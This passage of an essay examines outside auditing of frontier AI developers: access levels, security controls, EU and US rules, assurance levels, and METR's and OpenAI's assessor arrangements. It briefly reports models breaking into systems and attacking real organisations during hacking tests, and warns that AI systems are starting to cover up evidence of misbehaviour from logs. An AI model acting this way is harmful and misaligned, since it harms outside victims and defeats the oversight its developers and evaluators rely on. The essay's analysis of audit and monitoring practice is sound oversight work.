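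Anthropic's experience is better evidence that outside scrutiny works. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found the transcripts of Claude's fourth break-in while assembling material for METR, after its first search had missed them. Preparing for an outside review therefore exposed a gap in the internal one, and it required only old transcripts, not access to the model's weights.

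### Theft, carelessness and pretexts

Developers worry that deeper access will help competitors, criminals or foreign governments steal their work. The added risk depends partly on how many employees can already see the same material. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, or two person-years of access. If 2,000 employees could see the material all year, the visitors would add 0.1% to the total access. Even if each visitor were ten times as likely as an employee to leak something, they would increase the risk by 1%. But if only 50 employees could see the material, the visitors would increase the risk by 4%, or by 40% if they were ten times as likely to leak it. Both staff numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the risk of theft is a much stronger reason to limit access to closely held secrets than to information that most of the staff can read.

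Developers can also reply that a careless auditor endangers people outside the company too. The incidents in Irregular's tests support this, since one open connection let several developers' models attack real organisations. But the harm came from running capable models, with safeguards off, on badly isolated machines, and did not depend on deep access to the models' internals. A developer could keep auditors away from its weights, documents and staff and still have a similar accident. The security a developer demands should therefore depend on the harm an auditor's mistakes could cause, as well as on how secret the information is.

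Critics suspect that some developers use security as a pretext for avoiding scrutiny. Hurel and colleagues think that perceived security risks may be holding back outside evaluation, and they cite research showing that some major companies give outsiders almost no access to non-public models. They also cite a UK government paper from September 2025, which found that evaluators struggle to get the information they need and attributed this to security, privacy, commercial sensitivity and a lack of established practice. A developer that refuses access on security grounds may therefore have other reasons, and outsiders can seldom tell which mattered most.

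No one appears to have publicly proved that a developer invented a security concern. Developers could make such a suspicion easier to test by specifying what might leak and how, and by offering a safer way to see the material, such as a supervised reading room. If a developer also refused the safer option, security would be a less convincing reason for denying access.

### Binding rules and voluntary standards

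The European Union has the firmest rules. Under its AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must test them for dangerous capabilities, test them adversarially and assess the risks. The Act's code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. Companies that sign it promise to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, access to the model's internal components and to versions without safeguards. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

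Hurel and colleagues point out that the code also calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. An evaluator who asked for a model's activations and received only its answers would find it hard to show that the company had broken its promise.

In the United States, the main commitments are voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so auditors may need to renegotiate their access if the standards cover something they can't see.

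| Source | Status | Main provision on outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Companies must test and assess general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign, but linked to the Act | Sufficient access, information, time and resources for independent evaluators |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |
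| Frontier Model Forum report (August 2025) | Voluntary | Three purposes for outside assessments |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary | Minimum operating conditions for evaluators |
| AI Assurance Levels | A proposal | Four levels of confidence in an audit |
| Testing contracts | Binding on those who sign | Specific terms on access, secrecy and publication |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group of AI developers. According to Hurel and colleagues, its report says outside assessments can confirm that a developer's own tests were sound, check its claims with independent methods, or supply skills and staff the developer lacks. These purposes call for different access. An evaluator confirming the developer's results needs to see the original tests and transcripts, while one using independent methods may need only the model.

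Transluce will use the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI, which will help readers judge how much weight the pilot's findings deserve. A common format for these disclosures would also make evaluations easier to compare.

The EU code's wording on access, the Frontier Model Forum's three purposes and the accord's deadline all leave open how well an auditor must protect its keys, machines and records. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no widely accepted framework linking types of evaluation to the access they need and the security risks of that access. Each developer must therefore decide whether an auditor is secure enough. A small auditor with five clients could face five different sets of requirements, and another could get access after hardly any checks.

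### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They are different from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can see or change. An auditor with white-box access to a model could still provide little assurance about the company, for instance if it had to take the company's word for how staff use the model internally.

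| Level | What the audit involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly covers a particular system | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
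| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, so a company could still mislead even today's most thorough auditors in many ways. Reaching AAL-4 would require a way to check that the company had not hidden a model, a dataset or a set of test results. An enclave would not be enough, because it can prove which model ran inside it but not that the company has no others.

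Brundage and colleagues treat the theft of models and user data as one of four kinds of risk that auditors should examine, so the auditor and the developer would check each other's security. They suggest protecting secrets during an audit by showing some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The auditor would then need a way to check that the summary was accurate and that the developer had not influenced it.

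The paper recommends accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms. If accreditation included an inspection of the auditor's security, developers could rely on one thorough check instead of each doing their own. The paper also recommends that audit conclusions lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. For example, a change in the digest of the model's weights could trigger this.

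The paper's lead author works at the auditing nonprofit AVERI, and some of its other authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. All four organizations could gain work if audits became standard. The paper does address the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. It calls for new ways to fund audits, and for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

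### Security controls and who carries them out

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. They base the controls on established security principles. For example, evaluators should get only the access and data they need, for a limited time, and both sides should plan as if a breach will happen. Protection should also be proportionate to the risk.

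In a remote evaluation, each side controls different machines and records, so most controls need work from both:

| Control | What the developer has to do | What the evaluator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring credentials | Set the expiry date, scope and spending limit, and cancel the key at the end | Keep few copies and report when a staff member leaves |
| Security check before access | State its requirements and check the evidence | Show how it stores keys and separates them from other software |
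| Logging | Record requests to the model | Record activity on test machines and who reads transcripts |
| Deletion | Delete any test questions it promised not to keep | Delete transcripts and other files, including backups |
| Breach notice | Report breaches that may have exposed the evaluator's tests | Report lost keys, leaked files and models that leave the test environment |

When METR's key was stolen, only the developer could have capped the spending, so the limits on a key can't be left to the evaluator.

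A security check before access would be most useful if it examined the machines and scripts that will hold the key, because a general policy may not describe them accurately. METR has a detailed policy with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules limit what a careless colleague could reveal, but they would not have uncovered the flaw in the app that exposed METR's key. A developer could ask for a list of every place where its key will be stored and test whether strangers can reach any of them. Smaller evaluators may struggle with long questionnaires, so the check should be lighter for access to a public model than for access to an unreleased one without safeguards.

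Logging is harder when the tested model can reach the logs. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that the tools for observing them should count as security-critical. An evaluator can reduce this risk by sending its logs to a separate machine that the model can't write to. The logs are also sensitive, so access to that machine should be as restricted as access to the model.

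Deleting transcripts protects secrets but can destroy evidence. Anthropic searched old transcripts and found the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 about seven months after it happened. If a contract had required everyone to delete the transcripts after 30 days, the victims might never have learned what happened. The evaluator could instead delete its working copies and leave one encrypted copy with the developer or a neutral third party, together with a digest that both sides have signed. Opening that copy could require permission from both sides, or from an investigator if they disagreed.

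The contract needs to set a deadline for breach notices and list the people to notify. An evaluator that works for several developers should warn all of them about a fault in a shared test environment, even if it has seen only one developer's model misbehave. The contract therefore has to let the evaluator warn other clients without breaching confidentiality. It should also provide for notifying outside victims, who are not parties to the contract and may need to replace stolen passwords immediately.

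### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an evaluator can learn with different amounts of access. In these reports, Anthropic explains why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic shared some non-public material, and METR found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

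The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the risk that a misaligned model would cause serious harm. It relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

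METR had much deeper access for its next project, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation in which METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys and data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, so there was considerable uncertainty even with this much access.

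The deeper access affected METR's view of Anthropic's risk assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

| | May review | October review | November assessment and review |
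|---|---|---|---|
| What METR used | The February report and some extra non-public material | Only the internal August report | The private August report, extensive internal data and interviews |
| METR's view of the risk | Very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate | Probably low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment | Low, but the models might have crossed an early-warning threshold |
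| Redactions | – | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because competitors would want details of how a company speeds up its research.

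The redactions still make the findings harder to check. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

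Deeper access may often reduce how much of the evidence an auditor can publish, because more of it is secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator could then ask a second expert to examine the secret evidence without making it public.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. OpenAI announced its first four assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz considers it plausible that the programme fulfils the White House accord, as OpenAI says it does, but notes that OpenAI doesn't mention Altman's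 stronger promise.

The assessors have different subjects and limits:

| Assessor | Subject | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | First phase covers only that run |
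| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |

Goodfire's researchers will analyse the models' internals, so their work is the closest to white-box access. It is also the least like an independent audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, an offer Goodfire turned down. OpenAI has rules for its assessors on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods.

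The restrictions on talking to staff have attracted the most criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees can point out what outside researchers have missed. She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

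OpenAI has a reasonable security argument for restricting access to Slack, because the messages probably contain many secrets unrelated to the assessments. It could still let assessors search the relevant channels on a company computer. The argument for restricting conversations with employees is weaker, because assessors have to keep OpenAI's secrets anyway and OpenAI can request redactions before they publish. Approving conversations in advance could prevent an accidental disclosure, but it could also discourage an employee from raising a concern. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

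The rule on publishing what employees say has a similar problem. If an employee told Apollo that a manager had ignored a safety alert, Apollo could publish this only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent evidence, such as a record of the alert. The rule guards against rumours and mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true. Apollo's main protection is that it can say publicly when OpenAI has refused and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

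Transluce has negotiated the right to take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It will also publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its findings. These records could provide better evidence than the current debate does about whether security is a pretext for limiting access, particularly if they include OpenAI's reasons.

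By early December, Apollo was openly dissatisfied. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. If so, the pilot would create a security risk without much benefit, because Apollo's staff would still see confidential material.

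### New terms after the summer's incidents

Developers and evaluators have also changed how they run tests. Anthropic now asks evaluators to block internet access by default and keep keys outside the test environment, and Irregular has stopped using live internet access for now. AISI no longer allows internet access in its hacking tests as standard practice, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

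Jurkovic and colleagues began their October review before Anthropic announced its new policy on independent evaluators, and they expect future access agreements to have different terms. The most important term to drop would be the developer's right to veto a whole review. Anthropic did not use this right in October, but when an evaluator publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether the developer blocked a report or the evaluator never wrote one.

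Irregular has promised a white paper. It would help other evaluators most if it specified which network settings to check before a test, who should check them and when a monitor should stop the run. Developers could then write the same checks into every testing contract, so an evaluator with several clients could follow one set of rules.
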